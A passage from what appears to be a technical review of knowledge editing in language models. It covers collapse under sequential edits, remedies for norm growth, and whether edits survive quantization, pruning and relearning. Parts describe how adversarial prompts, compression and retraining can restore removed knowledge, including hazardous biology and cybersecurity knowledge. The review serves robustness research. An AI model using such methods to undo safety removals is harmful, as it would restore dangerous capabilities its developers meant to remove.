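Researchers have given more attention to deliberately hostile prompts. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) uses the term "superficial editing" for edits that pass the usual tests but revert when someone designs a prompt to bring back the old fact. It tested editing methods on three models with three kinds of attack, and most methods scored well on the standard measures but remained vulnerable to the attacks. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that some edited models give stable answers under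 repeated adversarial questioning, while others fluctuate. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) also tests facts that should stay the same after updates with 1 to 10,000 examples, using misleading questions that mix unrelated or conflicting concepts.

Editing can also make a language model more robust, as it did for classifiers in snow. *CREME* (2025) edits code-writing models so that they handle disturbed prompts better. Such an edit could still make a model worse at handling disturbances its designers didn't consider, which is the kind of harm the original-task penalty measures.

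None of these language-model studies measures that penalty with ordinary typing errors. Researchers could easily do so by asking the edited and unedited models the same questions unrelated to the edit, once with correct spelling and once with typing errors, and comparing how much accuracy each model loses.

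## Testing the model as edits accumulate

Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single batch. Someone who maintains a model is more likely to receive corrections week by week and apply each set to a model that already carries the earlier ones, which is called sequential editing. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) define it recursively as $M_t = E(M_{t-1}, S_t)$, where $M_0$ is the unedited model, $S_t$ is the set of edits made at step $t$, and $E$ is the editing method. A long enough sequence of edits can end in collapse, the loss of the model's general abilities.

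### Running the test

The total number of edits means little without the batch size. Ten thousand edits change the weights 100 times if made in batches of 100, but 10,000 times if made one at a time. Published tests run from about 100 edits to nearly all of CounterFact. Tests should use the batch size planned for real use and go well past the expected number of edits, because models often seem to work normally until shortly before they fail.

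Testing the newest edits after each step shows whether the method still works on the changed model. The oldest edits need a separate score because an average over all edits would hide the forgetting if, say, the last 100 succeeded 98% of the time and the first 100 only 40%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) checked all earlier edits after every ten new ones in its tests of ROME.

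General benchmarks take longer to run. Common choices are MMLU and GLUE, a set of short language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. Fang and colleagues ran theirs every 1,000 edits, which is too seldom for a method that may fail after 100. Perplexity can fill the gaps. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Big),$$

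where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, edited three models until they had versions at 23 levels of perplexity, and found that benchmark scores fell as perplexity rose. They used as few as 50 sentences for quick checks.

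A locality score can't replace a perplexity measurement. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, the locality score was perfect but perplexity was 6,275, compared with 68 for the unedited model. After a different edit, the locality score was zero but perplexity was unchanged from the unedited model.

Yang and colleagues count a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse, which is too lenient for anyone who has to keep using the model. After 107 ordinary MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B's perplexity had risen only from 37 to 100, but its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage had dropped from 68% to 49%. Measuring the rise in perplexity relative to the unedited model is a better way to detect damage than using a fixed limit. The test also needs to be repeated with the edits in different orders, because the number of edits a model takes before it fails can vary a great deal.

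### Early results

Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, testing ROME on four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records. At first, almost every new edit succeeded, but neighbourhood success fell, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, and its scores on four GLUE tasks gradually declined. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the set, a single edit made the model forget nearly everything. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted longer, to about 1,400 edits, and forgot about a third as many earlier edits along the way, but new edits failed more often from the start.

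Gupta and colleagues found that some of the edits that ended a ROME run also disabled a fresh model when made as its first edit. These edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal edits did. Gupta and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of ROME, though the experiment only shows that the implementation they used fails on particular facts. In their tests, no single MEMIT edit disabled the model.

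Yang and colleagues searched CounterFact and found that a single ROME edit caused collapse for 77 records in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama-2-7B. These are well under 1% of the dataset, so the failures are easy to miss in average scores. In the worst GPT-J case, perplexity rose from 50 to 184,391, and accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 75% to 52%, which is close to guessing. In the two GPT models, the subject of these edits was usually one common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". In Llama, it was often a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

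Li and colleagues tracked general ability over longer sequences of single CounterFact edits. These are their MMLU scores for Llama-2-7B. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

| Edits | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | PMET (%) | MEND (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
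| 1,000 | – | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

Guessing on MMLU would earn 25%, so a score of zero means the model no longer names any of the options. After 10,000 edits, models replied with empty strings or random characters. Li and colleagues conclude that most methods are suitable for no more than a few dozen edits. That fits ROME's results in this table, but PMET and MEND kept the score through 1,000 edits. On Mistral-7B, however, PMET reduced the MMLU score to zero within 20 edits. A benchmark score also can't show whether an edit was harmless or failed. Gupta and colleagues found that MEND lost earlier edits in GPT-J almost immediately.

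The two 2024 studies of Llama-2-7B also contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that the model scored 36.9% on four MMLU subjects before editing. After 107 ordinary CounterFact edits, it scored 36.8% with ROME and 25.6%, close to chance, with MEND. In the other study, ROME destroyed the model and MEND left it intact. Yang and colleagues had removed the facts that cause immediate collapse, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. There were only 21 such facts among nearly 22,000, so a random sequence of 100 has a 9% chance of containing one. The settings or the code must differ, and neither study supports a general ranking of methods.

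Li and colleagues' claim that models trained to follow instructions hold up better is weak for a similar reason. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama-2 did slightly better than the base version, but Mistral's instruction-tuned version scored zero while its base version scored 24.6%.

### How small edits add up

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* that the gradient-descent search for an edit's value vector runs longer than it needs to, which makes the target vectors more extreme than the answers require. Unedited Llama-3-8B gave facts it had already learned an average probability of 49%. Edited facts averaged 75% with AlphaEdit, 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET, the batch version of ROME.

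Writing such a vector usually enlarges the matrix. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, work this out for a ROME-style edit with $C$ set to the identity. Replacing the old value $Wk$ with $v$ changes nothing at right angles to the key $k$, so the squared norm of the matrix, meaning the sum of its squared entries, changes by

$$\|W'\|^2 - \|W\|^2 = \frac{\|v\|^2 - \|Wk\|^2}{\|k\|^2}.$$

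The first edit in the earlier two-dimensional example used $k = (1,0)$ and replaced a value of squared length 1 with one of squared length 4. The squared norm of the matrix rose from 2 to 5, which matches the formula.

The growth then feeds on itself. The old value is $Wk$, so it lengthens as $W$ grows. The new value is the old one plus a correction, so it lengthens too, and in the measurements of Liu and colleagues it lengthened faster. Let $\|v\|^2$ grow as $s_{\text{new}}\|W\|^2$ and $\|Wk\|^2$ as $s_{\text{old}}\|W\|^2$, and let $K$ be the typical value of $1/\|k\|^2$. Leaving out constant terms, each edit multiplies the squared norm by

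$$R = 1 + K(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}}),$$

which is greater than 1. With an invented $R$ of 1.001, the norm would be 1.6 times its original size after 1,000 edits, 12 times after 5,000 and 148 times after 10,000. Compound growth of this kind would explain why a model seems fine for so long and then fails quickly.

The proportional growth in an edited matrix's norm seems to slow over a long run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked one matrix in GPT-J through 10,000 MEMIT edits in batches of 100. Its norm rose 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits, from 106 to 5,590, and less than fourfold in the next 8,000. The sum of the absolute values of its entries rose only about sixfold over the whole run, so a small share of the entries must account for most of the growth in the norm.

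A matrix with a larger norm gives longer output vectors, and because every attention and MLP block adds its output to the hidden state, one block with very long outputs can dominate that state. In unedited Llama-3-8B, layer 8's MLP accounted for about 1% of the total length of these output vectors. After 10,000 edits, Gupta and colleagues measured 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, whose five edited layers together accounted for 85%. They argue that this dominance lets later edits succeed, because the edited layers can override the rest, but also makes the model lose abilities that depend on the other layers. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) complicates this account. It also found that edited matrices in GPT-2 XL kept growing while the others stayed constant, but it reports that the norm of the activations fell.

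Zhang and colleagues look at the directions of the matrix as well as its size. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T.$$

Each term takes the part of the input that lies along $v_i$, scales it by $\sigma_i$ and outputs it along $u_i$. The leading directions are those with the largest $\sigma_i$. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Llama-3-8B's MLP matrices from only the leading terms whose $\sigma_i$ add up to 5% of the total, and the model kept about 63% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. Random guessing can achieve a good part of that on two-choice tasks.

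They also added noise of equal total size to different groups of directions, and noise in the leading directions did by far the most harm. The comparison is not quite even, because each group holds the same share of the sum of the $\sigma_i$. The leading groups therefore contain fewer directions, and the same amount of noise disturbs each one more.

During 2,000 MEMIT edits in rounds of 100, GLUE scores and edit success held steady until about round 10 and had fallen almost to zero by round 20. By then the leading directions of the edited matrix were nearly at right angles to the original ones. The similarity between the leading part of the matrix as a whole and its original dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the model was already failing. Growth alone can also cause such a rotation. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1 has the first axis as its leading direction.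 Adding 2 to the second entry turns the leading direction by 90 degrees, although the matrix still maps the first axis exactly as before.

### Remedies for norm growth and rotation

Each remedy interrupts a different step. Gupta and colleagues stop the search for the value vector as soon as the new object is the most probable next token in every context used for the edit. This lowers the average probability of MEMIT's edited facts in Llama-3-8B from 77% to 41% and makes each edit much faster. They also penalise the size of the weight change, which adds one term to MEMIT's formula:

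$$\Delta = RK_1^T(C_0 + K_1K_1^T + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $R$ is again the gap between target and current values, and a larger $\lambda$ means a smaller change. They call the combination ENCORE.

Liu and colleagues' norm anchor, NAS, takes one line of code. It rescales each value vector to a fixed length $\tau$, the typical length of new values in the unedited model, before writing it. In the approximation above, each edit then shrinks the squared norm by a fraction $Ks_{\text{old}}$ and adds a constant $K\tau^2$, so the squared norm settles near $\tau^2/s_{\text{old}}$ instead of growing without limit. In 1,000 single edits from a fresh model, the anchor did not reduce edit success for MEMIT or AlphaEdit.

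Zhang and colleagues protect the leading directions with a filter called REVIVE. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the leading output and input directions, the filter replaces an update $\Delta$ with

$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I - UU^T)\,\Delta\,(I - VV^T),$$

which neither reads from the protected inputs nor writes to the protected outputs. The edited key may then no longer reach its target value exactly. AlphaEdit also projects its updates, but it estimates the directions to protect from sample facts, whereas REVIVE takes them from the original weights.

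The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact after the whole sequence of edits. Success means only that the new object is more probable than the old one.

| Method | Edits | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Neighbourhood success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 in batches of 100 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| ENCORE | 10,000 in batches of 100 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 |
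| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 in batches of 100 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 20,877 singly | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| NAS | 20,877 singly | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |

These improvements are large, and they also appear on general benchmarks. With ENCORE, the average score on six benchmark tasks stayed close to the unedited model's through 10,000 edits. When REVIVE was added to existing editors, the edited models kept 86% of their GLUE performance on average after 10,000 edits. Without it, GLUE performance was near zero by 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. With NAS, performance on most GLUE tasks was stable through all 20,877 edits, although paraphrase detection declined.

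Locality is much worse than these benchmarks suggest. A broken model scores about 50% on each measure in the table, because each measure compares two probabilities and either is equally likely to be higher by chance. With the three remedies, neighbourhood success is 60% to 62%, so roughly three quarters of the unedited model's margin over chance is gone. Some neighbours may be subjects of other edits in such a long sequence, which would explain part of the loss. Even so, the phrase "without model degradation" is accurate only for the benchmarks, not for the model's knowledge of related facts.

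The benefit of NAS also depends heavily on the editor it is used with. In Llama-3-8B, it delayed collapse from 400 to 1,500 edits for MEMIT, and from 4,000 to beyond 21,000 for AlphaEdit. The remedies don't establish which explanation of collapse is right. REVIVE targets directions, but it also limits the norm. After 10,000 edits, the norm of the GPT-J matrix was 163 with REVIVE and 20,947 without it.

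Another approach is to limit the damage by changing fewer layers for each edit. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one network to choose which layers to change for each edit and another to compute the changes. They report that the performance of existing methods begins to decline after about 5,000 of 20,000 zsRE edits in Llama-3-8B. HiEdit improved on RLEdit, a learned editor built for long sequences, by 8.5% on average while changing half as many layers per edit.

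### Judging outside evidence

Deployed models often receive retrieved documents along with a question, and have to weigh them against what they learned in training. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether 1,000 CounterFact edits change how a model does this for facts that nobody edited. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, he compared the remembered answer with an alternative:

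$$M(q,c) = \log P(\text{alternative}\mid q,c) - \log P(\text{remembered}\mid q,c).$$

The passage might match the model's memory, present the alternative as a genuine update, state it as a plain falsehood, or support the falsehood with an invented authority. A good model should have a large margin when it is right, so that a system can answer the clear cases and abstain on the rest. To measure this, Anand ranked decisions by margin and computed the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20% and so on. The area under the curve of these error rates rises when the model's confidence predicts its accuracy less well.

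The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 174 facts that the model knew well. One control repeated the evaluation with no edit. Another changed the same layers at random, by the same amount as the edits did. A series of stronger random changes showed how much harm random damage does. "Gentle LoRA" is fine-tuning with cautious settings.

| Change to the model | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread of margins, relative to before | Rise in error area |
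|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random, same size | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

The margins for false passages moved closer together, so the model distinguished less between cases. Random damage that cut MMLU to 37.25% raised the error area by only 0.088, less than MEMIT did while leaving MMLU almost intact. This is good evidence that the harm isn't just a general loss of ability. The edited layers caused the harm jointly, since reversing any one of MEMIT's five changes undid only about half of it.

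The claim that accuracy is unharmed is less certain. Every MMLU score in the study is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests a sample of 400 questions and a standard error of about 2.4 points. Gentle LoRA also tripled perplexity, so a tester following Yang and colleagues would have noticed a change. MEMIT is the stronger case because its perplexity barely rose.

Random noise controls for the size of a change but not for its structure. Anand tried a closer control, running the same editing procedure with the targets shuffled among the facts. After 100 edits, this control reproduced the whole loss of spread seen with a more aggressive LoRA setting. After 1,000, it destroyed the model, so it was no longer useful as a comparison. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would help show whether the harm from gentle LoRA comes from editing facts or simply from training. The order of the edits also mattered.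 In Mistral-7B, applying the same 1,000 edits in three different orders raised the error area by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149.

With documents from a real retrieval system, accuracy fell from 59% to 45% after MEMIT and to 47% after gentle LoRA. Every question came with one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document, so an ordinary system would probably lose less accuracy.

### Where optimistic and pessimistic results part

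In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues make the most general case against changing weights. They let models generate freely and used another language model to judge the output. On zsRE, scores for most weight-editing methods fell to near zero as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit held up best in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 69.5% edit success and 55.5% on rewordings, but only 8.6% on questions that required using the new fact. The baseline SCR, which stores new facts as text and retrieves them when needed, did better than every editor. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, SCR reached 90% after sequential edits and AlphaEdit reached 46%.

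The reported locality scores are low, at 8.4% for AlphaEdit in Llama-3.1. The printed definition compares answers before and after editing, so an unedited model should score 100%. The unedited DeepSeek model scores only 15.5%, so the test evidently compares answers with the dataset's instead. AlphaEdit's score of 8% in that model is therefore a drop of about half, which is serious but much smaller than a drop from 100% would be. The conclusion that editing consistently damages core abilities goes further than the results, because AlphaEdit left accuracy in mathematics almost unchanged after 100 edits.

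Ren and colleagues place the fragility in a model's weakest directions, where Zhang and colleagues place it in the strongest. The two studies decompose different things, however: hidden states in one, weights in the other. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value of a direction across $n$ hidden states and an edit shifts the state by $c_k$ along it, Ren and colleagues measure the relative change

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

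As they acknowledge, this is bound to be large where $\sigma_k$ is tiny, whether or not the direction matters to the model. For MEMIT and ROME, higher values went with lower edit success as edits accumulated, but both could simply be changing with the number of edits. AlphaEdit showed no clear relation between the two.

AlphaEdit appears in nearly all of these studies, which makes the differences between them easy to see.

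| Study | Model | Edits | Result for AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 10,000 zsRE, in batches of 100 | 90.6% edit success |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 19,086 zsRE, singly | 22.3% edit success |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 20,877 CounterFact, singly | 84.6% edit success |
| Ren and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | zsRE, free generation | 69.5% edit success |
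| Anand | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 CounterFact | 100% edit success, MMLU near chance |

The first two rows differ in batch size as well as length, and the row with single edits involves nearly 200 times as many changes to the weights. Ren and colleagues also score differently from the others, who supply part of the answer or only compare two probabilities. The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. In Anand's tests, three of five combinations of model and method fell to about chance on MMLU within 1,000 edits, while edit success stayed at 100% and neighbourhood success looked normal.

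The two Qwen results are the hardest to reconcile. Anand used the published settings for AlphaEdit but estimated the old keys from 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000, which may have weakened the method's protection of those keys. He also edited the instruction-tuned version of the model. Running MMLU on both versions at several points during editing, with the full sample, would show whether the model in the longer test had kept its general abilities or only its edits.

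## Testing the edit after compression and after relearning

Developers often compress a model before deploying it, which changes most of its weights, including those the edit set. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16, and pruning sets a share of the weights to zero. Either can accidentally undo an edit. Someone with access to the weights can also undo an edit deliberately by training the model on its old answers. Deliberate reversal matters most if the edit was meant to remove knowledge.

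### How rounding can hide an edit

The simplest kind of quantization rounds each weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write it as

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in the group is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. An edit that moves a weight from 2 to 10 then disappears at 4 bits, because both values round to 0. At 8 bits they round to about 1.6 and 9.4, so the change survives.

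Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, show that rounding hides a change exactly when the old and new weights lie in the same bin, the range of values that round to the same number. A change smaller than the step can therefore survive, so Zhang and colleagues are too strict in requiring a change to exceed it. For example, if a weight moves from 12 to 13, its rounded value at 4 bits changes from 0 to 25, although at 8 bits both values round to 12.5.

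If the weights lie evenly within their bins, a change of size $d < \Delta$ crosses a boundary with probability $d/\Delta$, and the rounded weight then moves by a whole step. The average movement is

$$\frac{d}{\Delta}\cdot\Delta = d,$$

the same as without rounding. In this case a small edit becomes large jumps in a few weights and no change in the others. It still works if the jumps add up to roughly the right change in the layer's output. But one very large weight can stretch the step so far that most other weights sit near the middle of the bin around zero, and small changes to those weights do vanish.

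### Compressing before or after the edit

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, combining ten methods in 417 ways, mostly on Llama-3-8B. They edited with fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT. For pruning they used Wanda, which removes the weights whose product with their typical input is smallest, and SparseGPT, which solves a regression problem to limit the damage. For quantization they used GPTQ, which adjusts other weights as it rounds, and AWQ, which protects the weights that multiply large inputs. They also included three methods for removing knowledge.

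They define two measures for a pair of methods. Let $a$ be edit success when the edit comes first and $b$ when compression comes first. At a single compression level,

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(a,b), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |a-b|.$$

The first measures the error that remains with the better order, and the second measures how much the order matters. Over a range of compression levels, both are areas under or between curves. The printed formula for order-free error uses the minimum, but the text and results use the maximum.

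The table gives edit success for ten batches of 50 zsRE edits, with partial credit for answers that share some tokens with the target. The first number in each cell is for editing before compression, and the second is for editing after compression.

| Compression | Fine-tuning (%) | MEMIT (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 89 | 100 |
| Wanda, 25% of weights removed | 96 / 99 | 70 / 95 | 87 / 95 |
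| Wanda, 45% removed | 65 / 94 | 75 / 72 | 37 / 74 |
| SparseGPT, 45% removed | 64 / 96 | 62 / 62 | 36 / 64 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 95 / 99 | 93 / 92 | 91 / 100 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 70 / 100 | 83 / 92 | 46 / 100 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 79 / 44 | 84 / 81 | 58 / 21 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 27 / 10 | 35 / 12 | 8 / 1 |

At 8 bits, every combination scored at least 94%. At 4 bits, the results depend heavily on the quantizer. Edits made with LoRA mostly survive AWQ, but GPTQ removes about four in ten of them. The same model's MMLU score falls only from 61% to 58%, so it wouldn't reveal this loss. The study's locality score wouldn't reveal it either, because even the unedited model scores just 4%.

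Compressing first usually works better with pruning and AWQ, while editing first works better with GPTQ. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues compress first, they decompress the model to edit it and then compress it again, so the edit goes through compression in both orders. Editing an already compressed model may help because the edit can compensate for errors that compression has introduced. It is still surprising that every fine-tuning and LoRA edit survives a second round of 3-bit AWQ, when the same quantizer removes many of them if the edit comes first. Anyone who relies on compressing first should test the final compressed file.

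The most prominent order effect in the paper is also the least reliable. When MEMIT is combined with Wanda at 25% pruning, edit success is 70% if editing comes first and 95% if pruning comes first, an order sensitivity of 0.24. The 70% is probably an anomaly. With editing first, success rises to 85% when Wanda removes more of the weights (35%), and at that level the order makes a difference of only one point. The same pair has an order sensitivity of 0.00 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.01 in Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. The order effects for fine-tuning and LoRA are more convincing because they persist across several levels of pruning.

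Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend compressing first, then removing knowledge, and editing last. But in their tests with Wanda, MEMIT and a removal method called RMU, edit success was higher when the edit came first than when it came last. In the base version of Llama-3-8B, the two sequences that began with the edit had the highest success, 99.5% each. In the instruction-tuned version, sequences that began with the edit scored 94.6% and 91.5%, and those that ended with it scored 86.7% and 86.0%.

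Ordinary pruning also says little about deliberate attacks, since *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) trains a pruning mask specifically to reverse edits.

### Newer tests of quantized edits

Later work has added little on whether edits survive compression. *LadderEdit* (2026) stores its edits as LoRA matrices and compresses those. After 2,000 zsRE edits in Llama-3-8B, storing the matrices in 8 bits lowered the average score only from 0.94 to 0.93. This agrees with the 8-bit results above, but the test rounded only the added matrices, not the model's original weights.

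In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) edited an already quantized 4-bit OpenLLaMA-3B to update facts about British companies, such as who runs BP. All five methods had edit success near 100% but paraphrase success between 12% and 28%. Lakra and Feng attribute the low paraphrase success to quantization, arguing that rounding erases small updates, but erased updates would also have failed on the original prompts. They did not test the same edits in a full-precision model, so the low paraphrase success could just as well come from the editing methods, which they had to adapt for this setting, or from the small base model.

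### Removed knowledge that returns after compression

Quantization has had its largest effects on edits that remove knowledge, a task called machine unlearning. Zhang and colleagues made models forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. With methods that also try to protect the model's other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits changed little.

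One method's results on the novels come from a test that gives the model the start of a passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the book.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| After removal | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

After removal, the model appears never to have been trained on the books. After quantization, its score on them is 89% of the quantized original's. Its score on related material it was meant to keep also rises, from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized original's 50.5. Quantization normally lowers such scores, so the rise is good evidence that rounding moved the model back towards its original state. Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to the very low learning rates that removal methods use to avoid damaging the model, which leave the weights almost unchanged.

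*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) reports no such recovery in Llama-2-7B, using the same texts and the same kinds of removal method. The method in the table above reduced the match with the novels to 0, and it stayed at 0 after 4-bit quantization. With another method, quantization lowered the score from 51.4 to 38.7. As a share of the original model's score at the same precision, that is a drop from 52% to 41%, whereas returning knowledge would have raised the share.

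Abitante and colleagues nonetheless say that quantization restores forgotten knowledge, and they propose removing the knowledge with LoRA so that the weight changes are larger. Their results mainly show that LoRA can protect the knowledge the model should keep. With one removal method, 4-bit quantization lowered the score for that knowledge from 60.1 to 50.2 after ordinary training, but only from 59.7 to 58.1 after training with LoRA.

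Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that compression undid some removals of knowledge but not others in the same model. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B, which lowered its accuracy on four-choice questions from 58% to 29% with RMU and 26% with gradient difference, where guessing would score 25%. RMU's removal survived 4-bit quantization with both AWQ and GPTQ. But after gradient difference, pruning 45% of the weights with Wanda raised accuracy to 46%, close to the 50% scored by a pruned model from which nothing had been removed. Pruning the same share with SparseGPT instead gave an accuracy of only 28%. Passing one compression test therefore doesn't show that a removal method will withstand other forms of compression.

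One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer weights. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the method in the table, the quantized model's match with the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4. With another removal method, however, it reduced a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2 at full precision. Ranjan and colleagues also concentrate the changes in a few layers, and report that their removals survive quantization to 4 and 8 bits better than others do.

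### Training on half the facts to recover the rest

A relearning test checks whether an edit has removed a fact or only blocked the usual route to it. The tester briefly trains the edited model on related or partial material and measures whether the old knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. In one version, which Deeb and Roger introduced in 2024, the tester splits the edited facts into two halves, trains the model on the old answers to one half and tests it on the other. If the facts are independent, learning that one athlete plays baseball reveals nothing about another athlete's sport. So if the old answers in the untrained half return more often than guessing would explain, the edit must have left some trace of them in the model.

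In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this test to study where in a model an edit should be made. They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only selected components, while also training on other facts and general text to limit side effects. They chose the components either by causal tracing, which measures a component's effect on the final answer, or by looking for fact-lookup layers, where information about the subject first enters the hidden state.

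For athletes, Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8, depending on the model, so the researchers edited the MLPs in those layers. Causal tracing often selected later layers, which turn the stored information into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that editing these later layers leaves the original fact stored in the model, which can still use it to answer other kinds of question.

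Their removal test supports this. They trained models to stop naming basketball as the sport of any basketball player, then asked the same question as multiple choice with four sports as options. Lower scores in the first two columns mean that less of the old answer remains.

| Components trained | Old answer, original prompt (%) | Old answer, multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
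| Attribution patching, a faster approximation | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

With attribution patching, the removal looks perfect on the original prompt but fails on three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. A model guessing at random would choose basketball about 25% of the time, so the fact-lookup result of 11% suggests that the model has learned to avoid the word.

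For the relearning test, the researchers edited the model to change the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, replacing each athlete's correct sport with one of the other two from basketball, baseball and football. They then trained LoRA matrices for 20 steps on the correct sports of half of those athletes. For the other half, up to 63% of the correct answers returned when causal tracing was used to choose where to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits were made to the fact-lookup layers.

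Guessing among three sports would give 33%, so roughly half of the 63% could be chance. The 20% is below chance, so many of the edited answers were still in place. Guo and colleagues also report that training the whole model, all the MLPs or even randomly chosen components was competitive with training the fact-lookup layers in this test. The relearning results are therefore better evidence against using causal tracing to place edits than for the more laborious search for lookup layers. The multiple-choice results support that search more strongly, because the fact-lookup edits of individual athletes beat all the alternatives there by more than 40 points.

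The test also depends on which facts are edited. When Guo and colleagues changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining the model on the original sport for half of the players restored it for all the others, because the model only had to learn one general rule. On CounterFact, at most 7% of the old answers returned with any method. CounterFact's facts have little in common, so retraining on some of them may not help recover the rest, even if the model still stores the old answers.

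### From removed facts to replaced ones

The 83% figure from Zhang and colleagues is a poor guide to how well an ordinary fact edit will last. Their removal methods make small changes throughout the model, whereas MEMIT changes only a few matrices and is designed to produce a specific new answer. In tests by Kolbeinsson and colleagues, MEMIT's edits survived 4-bit AWQ with no measurable loss. Fine-tuning and LoRA edits were less reliable at 3 bits, so the general warning that quantization can erase small changes may still apply to them.

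A failed removal brings back the old knowledge, but a failed replacement may produce a third answer. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that after ordinary fine-tuning, this answer was often a more common word of a similar kind. Kolbeinsson and colleagues report how many edits still work after compression, so their results don't show how many of the failed edits reverted to the old answer.

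The relearning results carry over more directly, because the athlete edits in that test were replacements. Whether they matter depends on the purpose of the edit. A company that corrects the name of its chief executive loses little if training can recover the old name. If the edit replaces a private address with a false one, recovering the real address defeats the purpose, even if the edited model gives every user the false one until it is trained further.

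## Finding out why an edit fails

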